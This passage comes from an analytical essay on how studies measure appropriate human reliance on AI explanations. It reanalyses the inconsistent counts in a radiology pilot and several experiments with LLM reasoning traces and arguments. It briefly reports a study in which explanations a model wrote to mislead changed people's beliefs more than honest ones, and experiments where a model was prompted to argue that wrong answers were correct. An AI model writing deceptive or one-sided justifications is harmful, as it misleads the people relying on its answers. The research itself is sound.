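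Ratings can show that users find an explanation confusing or dislike a system enough to avoid it. But Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust and confidence ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Of the 22 studies they examined, 20 collected subjective ratings alongside measures of behaviour.

### Simulated users

Some researchers replace human participants with a program that follows a fixed rule. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used simulated users to test whether explanations can help people decide which predictions to trust. They trained classifiers to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and explained each prediction with up to ten words. They scored the simulated users' trust decisions with F1.

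The F1 has a different meaning, though, because the researchers marked some words as unreliable and counted a prediction as trustworthy if it did not depend on them. The simulated user knew which words were unreliable and used the explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction. A high F1 therefore means that the explanation accurately showed when a prediction depended on the marked words.

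A prediction can be trustworthy in this sense and still be wrong. If a reviewer writes "what a wonderful way to waste two hours", a classifier may call the review positive because of "wonderful", which is reasonable evidence of a positive review. A simulated user who accepts that prediction is correct by the experiment's standard, but a person who accepts it in a trust study adds one to TF. A classifier might also get a review right by relying on a publisher's name that the researchers had marked as unreliable. Rejecting that prediction counts as a success in the simulation but as undertrust in a study with people.

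Simulated users can judge thousands of predictions at little cost, so they are good for discarding explanations that misrepresent the model. They can't show whether an explanation persuades people to accept errors, because a program has no trust for an explanation to increase or reduce. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran studies with people. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), participants chose the better of two classifiers, improved a model by changing its features and described what was wrong with a classifier. All three tasks concern a model as a whole, so these studies did not measure whether LIME helps people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones.

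## A pilot study with two radiologists

*Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* tests its trust table in a pilot study with two senior radiologists from the same hospital. They judged an AI's readings of chest X-rays and rejected nearly all the correct ones. According to the paper, the low scores are a sign that its measures can detect a lack of trust. But its published numbers contradict one another, and checking them shows how little we can learn from F1 about a doctor who rarely accepts the AI's readings.

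### What the radiologists saw

The researchers trained a ResNet18, a standard neural network for classifying images, to detect pneumonia caused by COVID-19. Their dataset contained 2,040 X-rays from Son Espases University Hospital in Palma, Spain. COVID-19 was the only lung disease in the set, so they counted any sign of lung disease as COVID-19. The model classified 80% of the test images correctly.

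The researchers used GradCAM to explain each prediction. The method takes the outputs of the filters in one of the network's layers, usually the last one whose outputs still correspond to locations in the image. It weights each output by how strongly it affects the prediction and adds them up to produce a map of the most important areas. The researchers thought doctors might find the full map hard to read, so they showed the radiologists only the pixels whose importance was above a threshold of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

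Each radiologist judged 80 images in random order. Both saw the same 40, and each saw another 40 that the other did not, for a total of 120 different images. The screen showed the X-ray, the prediction and the highlighted areas, but not the true diagnosis. The radiologists could only agree or disagree with the prediction and explanation together.

### How the paper explains the low scores

The paper reports an F1 of 0.17 for User 1, the hospital's head radiologist, and 0.03 for User 2, an assistant doctor. It concludes that neither trusted the explanations and compares both to its hypothetical user who never trusts.

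The paper attributes the low scores to a "trust trajectory", in which an AI's mistakes make people trust its later predictions less, even the correct ones. This may have happened, but the radiologists never learned the true diagnoses, so only mistakes they noticed themselves could have reduced their trust. Comparing their early decisions with their late ones would be a simple test of this explanation.

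The 2024 preprint reports nearly the same scores but explains them differently. It attributes them to known problems with GradCAM, whose maps are coarser than the X-ray and can highlight the wrong place when enlarged. It also suggests that the radiologists may have been biased against the AI. Any of these explanations could be right, and F1 can't distinguish between them.

The paper also reports that trust fell as the display included more pixels. If so, doctors may prefer a small highlighted area. But by the journal's counts, User 1 accepted nine predictions and User 2 accepted two across the four thresholds. That is an average of fewer than three acceptances per threshold, so one or two different answers could change the pattern.

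### The follow-up questionnaire

The researchers then asked the radiologists about selected images to find out whether they had doubted the diagnosis or the explanation. One question was whether the image showed any disease. In the other two, the researchers said a radiologist had diagnosed the patient as ill or as healthy, and asked whether the participant agreed.

The journal version says the answers confirm a lack of trust in either the prediction or the explanation. The preprint gives the individual answers, which are more informative. In four of them, a radiologist who had rejected the AI's output in the main task gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI. In one case, User 1 found disease on an X-ray that the AI had also classified as showing disease. User 1 had rejected the AI's output, and the trust table counts that rejection as undertrust.

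In two of the four cases, the radiologist might have been deferring to the supposed colleague. Deference can't explain the other two, because one question mentioned no colleague and in the other case User 1 disagreed with a colleague who had supposedly called a sick patient healthy.

These answers suggest that some of the rejections were about the highlighting, not the diagnosis. We can't tell how many, because the researchers chose the questions based on each radiologist's earlier responses. One possible reason is that about three quarters of the model's predictions on the test images were "no COVID-19". GradCAM still highlights something on these X-rays, although there is no diseased area to point to, so a doctor could agree that the lungs are clear and still find the highlighting senseless.

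### A kappa of 0 and 85% agreement

On the 40 shared images, User 1 accepted six predictions and User 2 accepted none, so they gave the same answer on 34, or 85%. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

User 2 rejected every image, so the two radiologists agreed on the 85% of images that User 1 rejected. The agreement expected by chance is also 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0. Kappa would still be 0 if User 1 had accepted a different six images, or 20 images.

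The paper rightly warns against reading this kappa as a lack of consensus, but says elsewhere that the shared images "revealed a lack of consensus". The 85% agreement isn't strong evidence of consensus either, because two doctors who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they think of the individual predictions. They never both accepted the same image, so we can't tell from the data whether they would agree on which predictions deserve trust.

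### Two versions of the counts

In the preprint, User 1 accepted 14 of the AI's 16 incorrect predictions, but in the journal version, User 1 rejected 14 of them. The first two columns below show the scores recalculated from each version's counts, and the third shows the scores printed in the journal's summary table.

| User 1, all 80 images | Preprint counts | Journal counts | Journal's summary table |
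|---|---|---|---|
| **TT** | 7 | 7 | |
| **TF** | 14 | 2 | |
| **UT** | 57 | 57 | |
| **UF** | 2 | 14 | |
| **Predictions trusted** | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| **Precision** | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| **Recall** | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **F1** | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| **Specificity** | 0.13 | 0.88 | |
| **J** | −0.77 | −0.02 | |

The summary table in the journal version still gives a precision of 0.33, which comes from the preprint's counts. The journal version's own counts give 7/9, or 0.78. Its printed F1 of 0.17 also matches the preprint's counts, which give 0.165 before rounding.

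F1 barely changes between the two versions, although User 1 accepts almost every error in one and rejects almost every error in the other. User 1's F1 is 14 / (14 + TF + 57). TF must be between 0 and 16, so F1 must be between 0.16 and 0.20. It stays low however User 1 treats the errors, because User 1 rejected 57 correct predictions. A reader who saw only the F1 could not tell that 12 decisions had moved from one column of results to the other.

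The rest of the summary table has similar problems. Each cell below gives the printed figure first, then the figure recalculated from the journal's counts.

| | Predictions trusted | Precision | F1 | Share trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User 1, all images** | 21 / 9 | 0.33 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.11 |
| **User 2, all images** | 14 / 2 | 0.06 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.03 |
| **User 1, shared images** | 6 / 6 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
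| **User 2, shared images** | 0 / 0 | 0 / undefined | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

User 2's figures are inconsistent. The printed precision of 0.06 and share of 0.20 require 16 trusted predictions, but the printed total is 14. That total matches the preprint, whose counts for User 2 add up to 78 images instead of 80. For User 1's shared images, the precision comes from the journal's counts but the F1 comes from the preprint's. The table also lists all 40 shared predictions as correct, but according to the counts only 32 were.

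These mistakes affect the paper's claim that the older measure used by Lai and Tan, the share of predictions a person follows, gives slightly higher trust levels than the paper's own scores. By the journal's counts, User 1's share is 0.11 and F1 is 0.19, so the older measure gives the lower value.

### Which counts are right

Some evidence favours the journal's counts over the preprint's. By the preprint's counts, User 1 accepted 88% of the incorrect predictions but only 11% of the correct ones, which would be strange for an experienced radiologist. The preprint also cites the questionnaire as a sign that users won't accept an incorrect prediction, yet by its counts User 2 accepted 13 of 14 incorrect predictions. Most of User 1's figures would make sense if someone swapped the labels TF and UF in the preprint and later corrected the journal's matrices but only part of its summary table.

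The journal's agreement table, used to calculate kappa, shows User 1 accepting six shared images. This matches the journal's counts, while the preprint's counts would give ten. But the match doesn't independently confirm the journal's counts, because User 2 accepted nothing and the table therefore follows from User 1's total alone. Any mistake in the journal's counts would carry over to the table.

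Only the radiologists' individual answers can settle the question. In June 2024, the researchers deposited a dataset, *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2024), that has two files of user results. The journal version links to a separate deposit. Counting how often each radiologist agreed would show which version is right, even without the true diagnoses. The journal's counts imply that User 1 agreed 9 times and User 2 agreed 2 times, while the preprint's imply 21 and 14 times.

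### Did the radiologists trust the right predictions?

Even if the journal's counts are right, User 1's precision of 0.78 does not show good judgement. The AI was right about 64 of the 80 images (80%), so the predictions User 1 accepted were correct slightly less often than the AI's predictions overall. User 1 accepted nine predictions, seven of them correct, for an F1 of 0.19. Someone who accepted nine at random would accept 7.2 correct ones on average and have an F1 of about 0.20.

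User 1's rejections were no more informative. Of the 71 rejected predictions, 14 (20%) were wrong, the same as the AI's overall error rate. User 1 accepted 10.9% of the correct predictions and 12.5% of the incorrect ones, so J, the first rate minus the second, is about −0.02. User 2's J is −0.05. Both users' trust decisions were therefore almost unrelated to whether the AI was right.

That doesn't show that the radiologists couldn't tell correct predictions from wrong ones. If User 1 had accepted one more correct prediction and one fewer error, precision would have been 0.89 and J would have been +0.06. User 1 also accepted only nine predictions, so even if all nine had been correct, J would have been only 9/64, or 0.14. A radiologist who can spot the AI's errors but dislikes most of the highlighting would get much the same score as one who can't judge the AI at all.

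The 80 decisions may also not be fully independent, because the researchers treated the same saliency map at different thresholds as separate samples. If some X-rays appeared at more than one threshold, each radiologist judged fewer than 80 different predictions, and the results depend even more on a few patients.

### What the pilot can support

Both radiologists accepted very few of the AI's correct predictions. User 1 accepted 7 of 64 and User 2 accepted 1 of 64, and these figures are the same in both versions. This is good evidence that these two doctors were willing to endorse little from this combination of model, highlighting and question, which is a useful warning for any hospital considering the system.

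The pilot can't show whether GradCAM helped or harmed, because the radiologists never judged predictions without it.

Other studies have had more participants or a more useful comparison. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested three types of explanation for chest X-rays with 85 healthcare practitioners. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without help, then with an AI, and then with the AI and GradCAM heatmaps. Comparing the last two conditions gives an estimate of what the heatmaps add, which the pilot can't provide.

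Adding a control condition to the pilot would not be enough unless the researchers also changed the question. Doctors who saw GradCAM's highlighting could disagree with either the highlighting or the diagnosis, so they would probably reject more predictions than doctors who saw only the diagnosis, even if the highlighting had no effect on what they believed about the patients.

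## Experiments on natural-language explanations

Language models usually give reasons for their answers in ordinary prose, and the reasons for a wrong answer can read as well as those for a right one. Palod and colleagues tested whether such reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Unlike in the pilot with two radiologists, their experiment had a control group that saw no explanation, and participants were asked about the AI's answer separately from the explanation.

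### Five ways to present an answer

The questions came from JEE-Bench, a set of maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The language model DeepSeek R1 provided the answers. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online. The researchers wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves.

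They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone saw the questions and DeepSeek R1's answers. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation:

- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek R1 wrote before it answered.
- **Summary:** a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by another model.
- **One-sided argument:** up to 250 words on why the answer was correct, which the model DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards.
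- **For-and-against explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, also by DeepSeek V3.

For the one-sided argument, DeepSeek V3 was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. The for-and-against explanation had to include objections even if the answer was correct. In the paper's example, DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly, and the objections described possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of ½, without identifying any in the solution.

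Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them correct. Four of the questions were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each participant. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. They then judged whether the answer was correct, and each correct judgement added $0.25 to their basic pay of $3.

### Different scores, different winners

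The table gives the published scores, along with those of an always-trust user.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 53.3% | 60.9% | 0.569 | 0.547 | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| **Summary** | 55.4% | 64.6% | 0.596 | 0.570 | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| **One-sided argument** | 56.2% | 75.0% | 0.643 | 0.592 | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| **For-and-against explanation** | 59.1% | 67.7% | 0.631 | 0.606 | 60.4% | 46.9% |
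| **Reasoning trace** | 57.9% | 76.0% | 0.658 | 0.589 | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| **Always-trust user** | 50.0% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.556 | 50.0% | 100% |

The reasoning trace has the highest F1, while the for-and-against explanation has the highest precision and F0.5. They tie on accuracy, the share of judgements that were right. (With the recomputed F0.5 of 0.608, the trace would narrowly lead on that score too.)

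Every group scores below the always-trust user on F1. On F0.5, only the group without an explanation scores below that user, and the other four groups, which all had explanations, score above.

The trace has a higher F1 score than the for-and-against explanation because people who saw the trace accepted more answers, 64.5% compared with 57.3%. Accepting answers at random at those rates would give F1 scores of about 0.563 and 0.534, a difference of 0.029. The actual difference is 0.027, so the higher acceptance rate accounts for all of it.

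### Did only one explanation improve discrimination?

The acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the for-and-against explanation helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The last three columns below are calculated from those rates. *d′* measures discrimination, and a lower *c* means people trust more readily.

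| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **Summary** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| **One-sided argument** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **For-and-against explanation** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| **Reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

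Discrimination was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and highest with the trace. The trace also made people more willing to trust, while the for-and-against explanation barely changed their willingness. The trace was therefore persuasive and, judging by these figures, as informative as the for-and-against explanation.

The for-and-against, summary and trace groups all accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the group without an explanation, although the trace group's acceptance of wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower. The researchers, however, base their claim on the for-and-against group being the only one that did both. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the four explanations. Yet the paper's introduction states that traces and one-sided arguments increased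 false trust.

A better argument for the for-and-against explanation is that it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Out of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, people who saw it would accept about 47 of the wrong ones and reject 32 of the correct ones, compared with 54 and 25 for people who saw the trace. If accepting a wrong answer is *r* times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the for-and-against explanation does less harm overall when *r* is above about 1.02.

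However, once *r* is above 1.44, rejecting every answer is better still, so the for-and-against explanation is the best choice only over a narrow range. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people kept the same acceptance rates, that range would run from about 4.1 to 5.8. Someone who thinks accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one would do best to reject every answer at either level of accuracy, because people were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation.

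### How certain the differences are

The appendix tests the differences with regressions that allow for variation between participants and between questions. Two of the results about people's judgements are statistically significant:

- The odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with no explanation as with the for-and-against explanation (*p* = 0.032).
- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the for-and-against explanation (*p* = 0.017).

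The appendix gives the simple difference in accuracy between the for-and-against explanation and no explanation as 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0. That interval includes zero, as does the one for the difference in accepting wrong answers, so both differences are doubtful.

The regression intervals are also suspiciously narrow. For the accuracy comparison, the raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.74, with an interval from about 0.50 to 1.11 if every judgement is treated as independent. The regression allows for differences between people and questions, which would normally widen the interval, but its interval is narrower, from 0.53 to 0.97.

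The regressions compare every group with the for-and-against group, so they don't test the trace against no explanation. They show no significant difference in accuracy between the trace and the for-and-against explanation (odds ratio 1.01, *p* = 0.93). When half the answers are wrong, accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so this comparison also tests discrimination. It gives no reason to think that the for-and-against explanation improved discrimination but the trace didn't.

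With about 200 judgements per group, a difference in *d′* between two groups is uncertain by about ±0.5. This is larger than both the 0.04 difference between the trace and the for-and-against explanation and the gain of roughly 0.4 that each shows over no explanation. Measured by J, both gains are about 15 points, with intervals from roughly −5 to +34.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the same two wrong answers account for half of each group's judgements about wrong answers.

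The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent. For the summary group, one table gives a recall of 64.6% and another gives 66.0%. The precision, recall and F1 scores are consistent with 192 judgements in four of the groups and 184 in the no-explanation group. The acceptance rates are consistent with 200 judgements in three groups and 192 in the for-and-against and no-explanation groups. Each person made eight judgements, so the researchers most likely left one or two people out of some analyses, but they don't mention this in the paper. The mismatches are never more than 1.4 points and don't change which group comes first on any score.

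### Results by familiarity with the question

Participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem given time, or could not solve it. The table shows how often their judgements of the AI were right. The paper doesn't report the number of judgements in each cell, so the numbers in brackets are reconstructed from its rounded percentages.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
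|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| **Summary** | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| **One-sided argument** | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| **For-and-against explanation** | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |
| **Reasoning trace** | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |

Palod and colleagues say that the for-and-against explanation helps most when people aren't confident that they can solve a problem. Among people who thought they might solve it, this explanation had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. Among those who could not, the trace did better on both measures. Each cell had about 90 judgements, so neither difference is strong evidence.

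People without an explanation claimed to know the answer to 18% of questions, compared with 6% in the trace group. Chance could have produced some of this difference. The explanations may also have contributed, because the trace group rated each question after reading the explanations for earlier ones, and several long derivations might have made them less sure of what they knew.

The group without explanations included more people who already knew the answer, which raised its score because they could judge the AI without help. Among judgements by people who did not know the answer, accuracy was 47% with no explanation, 55% with the summary, 57% with the one-sided argument, and 60% with either the for-and-against explanation or the trace. The gap between 47% and 60% has an interval of about 3 to 24 points if the judgements are independent. This is the study's strongest sign that explanations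 helped people who needed them, but the comparison was chosen after the results were known, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it had for 83.0% of one-sided arguments, 72.4% of for-and-against explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. People who saw one-sided arguments also accepted the largest share of wrong answers, so asking users which of the four they found helpful would have led a developer to choose the worst one for catching errors.

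The published percentages are also enough to work out what people accepted after each kind of rating.

| | Judgements | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace, helpful** | 113 | 89% | 84% |
| **Trace, not helpful** | 87 | 53% | 22% |
| **For-and-against, helpful** | 139 | 73% | 45% |
| **For-and-against, not helpful** | 53 | 52% | 50% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. The trace group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came almost entirely from cases where people did not find the trace helpful. With the for-and-against explanation, people told right answers from wrong ones only when they found the explanation helpful.

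Participants rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was correct, so their decision may have influenced the rating. Someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to say that its reasoning helped. The ratings therefore don't establish that a clear trace stops people from using their own judgement.

### One-sentence explanations of car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on an easier subject, asking 240 people whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three car experts decided the correct answers. Each participant saw 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 12 of them. Participants received a fixed payment.

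Half of the participants saw a short explanation of the advice. Half of those who saw the explanation, and half of those who didn't, saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the written specifications as well as the overall verdict. This made four groups of 60. J, precision and F1 are calculated from the published results.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | J | Precision | F1 | Correct decisions |
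|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict only** | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 61.8% |
| **With separate verdicts** | 72.1% | 63.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 63.1% |
| **With an explanation** | 71.8% | 60.0% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 63.9% |
| **With both** | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" as the share of final decisions that were correct. Explanations increased it by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 percentage points for people who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was significant in a preregistered one-sided test (*p* = 0.025).

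The improvement doesn't show that people became better at recognising wrong advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A test of whether explanations affected responses to correct and wrong advice differently found no significant difference (the paper gives the *p*-value as 0.404 in one place and 0.387 in another). J rose by 2.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 7 points either way.

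As in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people did better when they followed the AI more because it was more reliable than they were. Following all of its advice would have made them right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best group. F1 also rises across the table, from 0.73 to 0.78, because people followed the AI more, while precision barely changes.

Mishra and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and their experiment shows how easily people rely on an uninformative cue. They chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts from the photographs and specifications agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was correct. Yet when the verdicts agreed, showing them increased the share of wrong advice that people followed from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference.

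The explanations were also unlikely to expose an error. Each was one or two sentences long, and GPT-5.1 was instructed to avoid language in the overall explanation that would reveal a conflict between the photographs and the specifications. A buyer who reads that a car is fairly priced for its mileage learns what the AI concluded but gets no new evidence about the car.

### Sources and contradictions

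The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a made-up language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers beforehand with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI so they could control whether each answer was correct, whether it had an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw several of these combinations.

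Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources also made them rely more on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, but made them rely less on incorrect ones, which improves discrimination between the two. A plausible reason is that links lead to evidence the model didn't write. This benefit depends on the links being accurate and relevant, and Kim and colleagues recommend providing sources only on that condition.

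People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. An explanation would contradict itself if, for example, it said that Paris had hosted three Summer Olympics and Tokyo two, but concluded that Paris had not hosted more.

This second finding is less secure. The researchers used contradictions that the models had produced rather than adding them at random, and these occurred in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed in other ways, such as having wrong answers that were easier to doubt. The result still fits the idea that explanations help when they look worse for wrong answers than for right ones.

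*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), by Si, Goyal and colleagues, had already shown the danger of explanations that are wrong but consistent. In its experiment, 80 people checked factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanations were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and faster, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The experiment also tested showing people reasons why a claim was true alongside reasons why it was false, similar to the for-and-against explanation that Palod and colleagues later tested. Each group had only 16 people, so the estimates of these effects are imprecise.

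Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that explanations a model wrote to mislead changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did.

### Choosing the argument to suit the user

A one-sided argument may still be useful if the system chooses which side to argue based on how much the person already trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the correct answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI.

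Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed people arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low, and arguments against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

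The adaptive method corrects people's readiness to trust when it is too low or too high, so it could help even if the arguments are little guide to whether a particular answer is right. The for-and-against explanation instead gives everyone both sides. A practical drawback of the adaptive method is that it needs to know how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour, but their estimates weren't accurate enough, so a real system would have to keep asking users.

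### How far the results agree

In the experiments, explanations in favour of an answer consistently made people more likely to accept it when it was correct. It is less clear whether they also make people accept more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that they do. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points in the exam experiment, and explanations raised it by 2.3 points in the car experiment, but either difference could be due to chance. The reasoning trace had almost no effect on acceptance of wrong answers.

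Much of the studies' apparent disagreement about whether explanations improve decisions comes from how often the AI was right. In the car experiment it was right 75% of the time, so people made better decisions by following it more. In the exam experiment it was right half the time, so accepting more answers indiscriminately didn't help, and accuracy could improve only if people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

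The remaining difference is in discrimination. J rose by about 15 points with the reasoning trace and 10 with the one-sided argument, but by only 2.4 with the explanations of car prices. A plausible reason is that a high-school graduate can check some of the steps in a derivation, even if she couldn't have produced it, but has nothing to check in a sentence about a car's mileage. The benefit of sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this.

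But the results would also fit a small improvement of the same size in both experiments, because the gap between 15 and 2.4 points is uncertain by about 20 points either way. To find out whether checkable explanations work better, researchers would have to vary how checkable the explanations are within one experiment, with several times as many people per group as Palod and colleagues had.

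## Measures that use the person's own first answer

A doctor who never looks at the AI's advice could get the same trust table as the doctor who accepted 60 correct diagnoses and 5 incorrect ones. Suppose she judges whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia and is right 75% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. She gives the same answer as the AI for 60 of the 80 patients it is right about and 5 of the 20 it is wrong about. Researchers who count a matching answer as acceptance would record an F1 of 0.828 and a J of 0.50, though both scores come entirely from her own medical skill.

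The trust table doesn't record what a person would have decided alone. Someone who accepts a correct prediction because she already knew the answer counts the same as someone the explanation persuaded. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, raise this problem and an ethical one. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, it matters whether she gave up a right one because of the AI or would have been wrong anyway.

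### Answering twice

Researchers can find out by asking for two answers:

1. The person answers without help.
2. She sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation.
3. She answers again, and can keep or change her first answer.

Psychologists who study advice call this a judge-advisor system. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected an answer before showing the advice. In a yes-or-no task, each case then has one of eight outcomes:

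| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Trust table | Name used by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | TT | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | UT | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | UF | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | TF | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |
| Right | Right | Right | TT | Left out |
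| Right | Right | Wrong | UT | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | TF | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | UF | Left out |

In the last four rows, the AI agrees with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because someone who keeps that answer could be relying on the AI or on their own judgment. In the first four rows, the AI and the person disagree at first, so exactly one of them is right.

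### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after seeing correct advice:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps after seeing wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

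In a yes-or-no task, these are recall (the share of correct predictions trusted) and specificity (the share of incorrect predictions rejected), calculated only for cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. They have to be read together for the same reason. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on recall and 0 on specificity, and someone who never switches scores the reverse.

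Adding the two ratios and subtracting 1 gives J for disagreements, which is how much more often the person switches when the AI is right than when it is wrong. For the doctor who ignores the AI, relative AI reliance is 0/20 and relative self-reliance is 15/15, so her J for disagreements is 0. Her J in the full trust table was 0.50, which did not show that she ignored the AI.

The ratios are also more sensitive than recall and specificity to a change in how people use advice. If people never abandon a right answer that the AI agrees with, and *h* is the share of first answers that were right when the advice was correct, then

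recall = *h* + (1 − *h*) × relative AI reliance.

When *h* is 0.75, an explanation that raises relative AI reliance by 40 points raises recall by only 10.

### When F1 rises but final decisions don't improve

Suppose the doctor who ignored the AI now sees an explanation with each of its diagnoses. The explanations lead her to switch to the AI's answer in 10 of the 20 cases where she was wrong and the AI was right, but also in 10 of the 15 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong.

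| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **First answers right** | 75 | 75 |
| **TT, TF, UT, UF** | 60, 5, 20, 15 | 70, 15, 10, 5 |
| **F1** | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 0/20 = 0 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 15/15 = 1 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| **Final answers right** | 75 | 75 |

Her F1 goes up, but she still diagnoses 75 patients correctly, because the explanation helped ten patients and harmed ten others. J for the full table falls from 0.50 to 0.125, which would show that something had gone wrong. The two ratios also show the problem, since she switched in 67% of the disagreements where she should have kept her answer and in only 50% of those where she should have switched.

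### Good trust decisions and better final decisions

Rejecting wrong advice always leaves the person with the right answer in a yes-or-no task, but it may not when there are more than two possible answers. For example, a doctor might rightly reject an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia but then diagnose bronchitis when the patient has heart failure. Her rejection counts as a success in the trust table, even though the patient still gets the wrong treatment.

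Final decisions can also improve without any skill at judging advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, they improved because people followed a more accurate AI more often.

A stricter goal is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. In the pneumonia example, both are right about 60 patients from the start, so the doctor's final score is

60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 15 × relative self-reliance,

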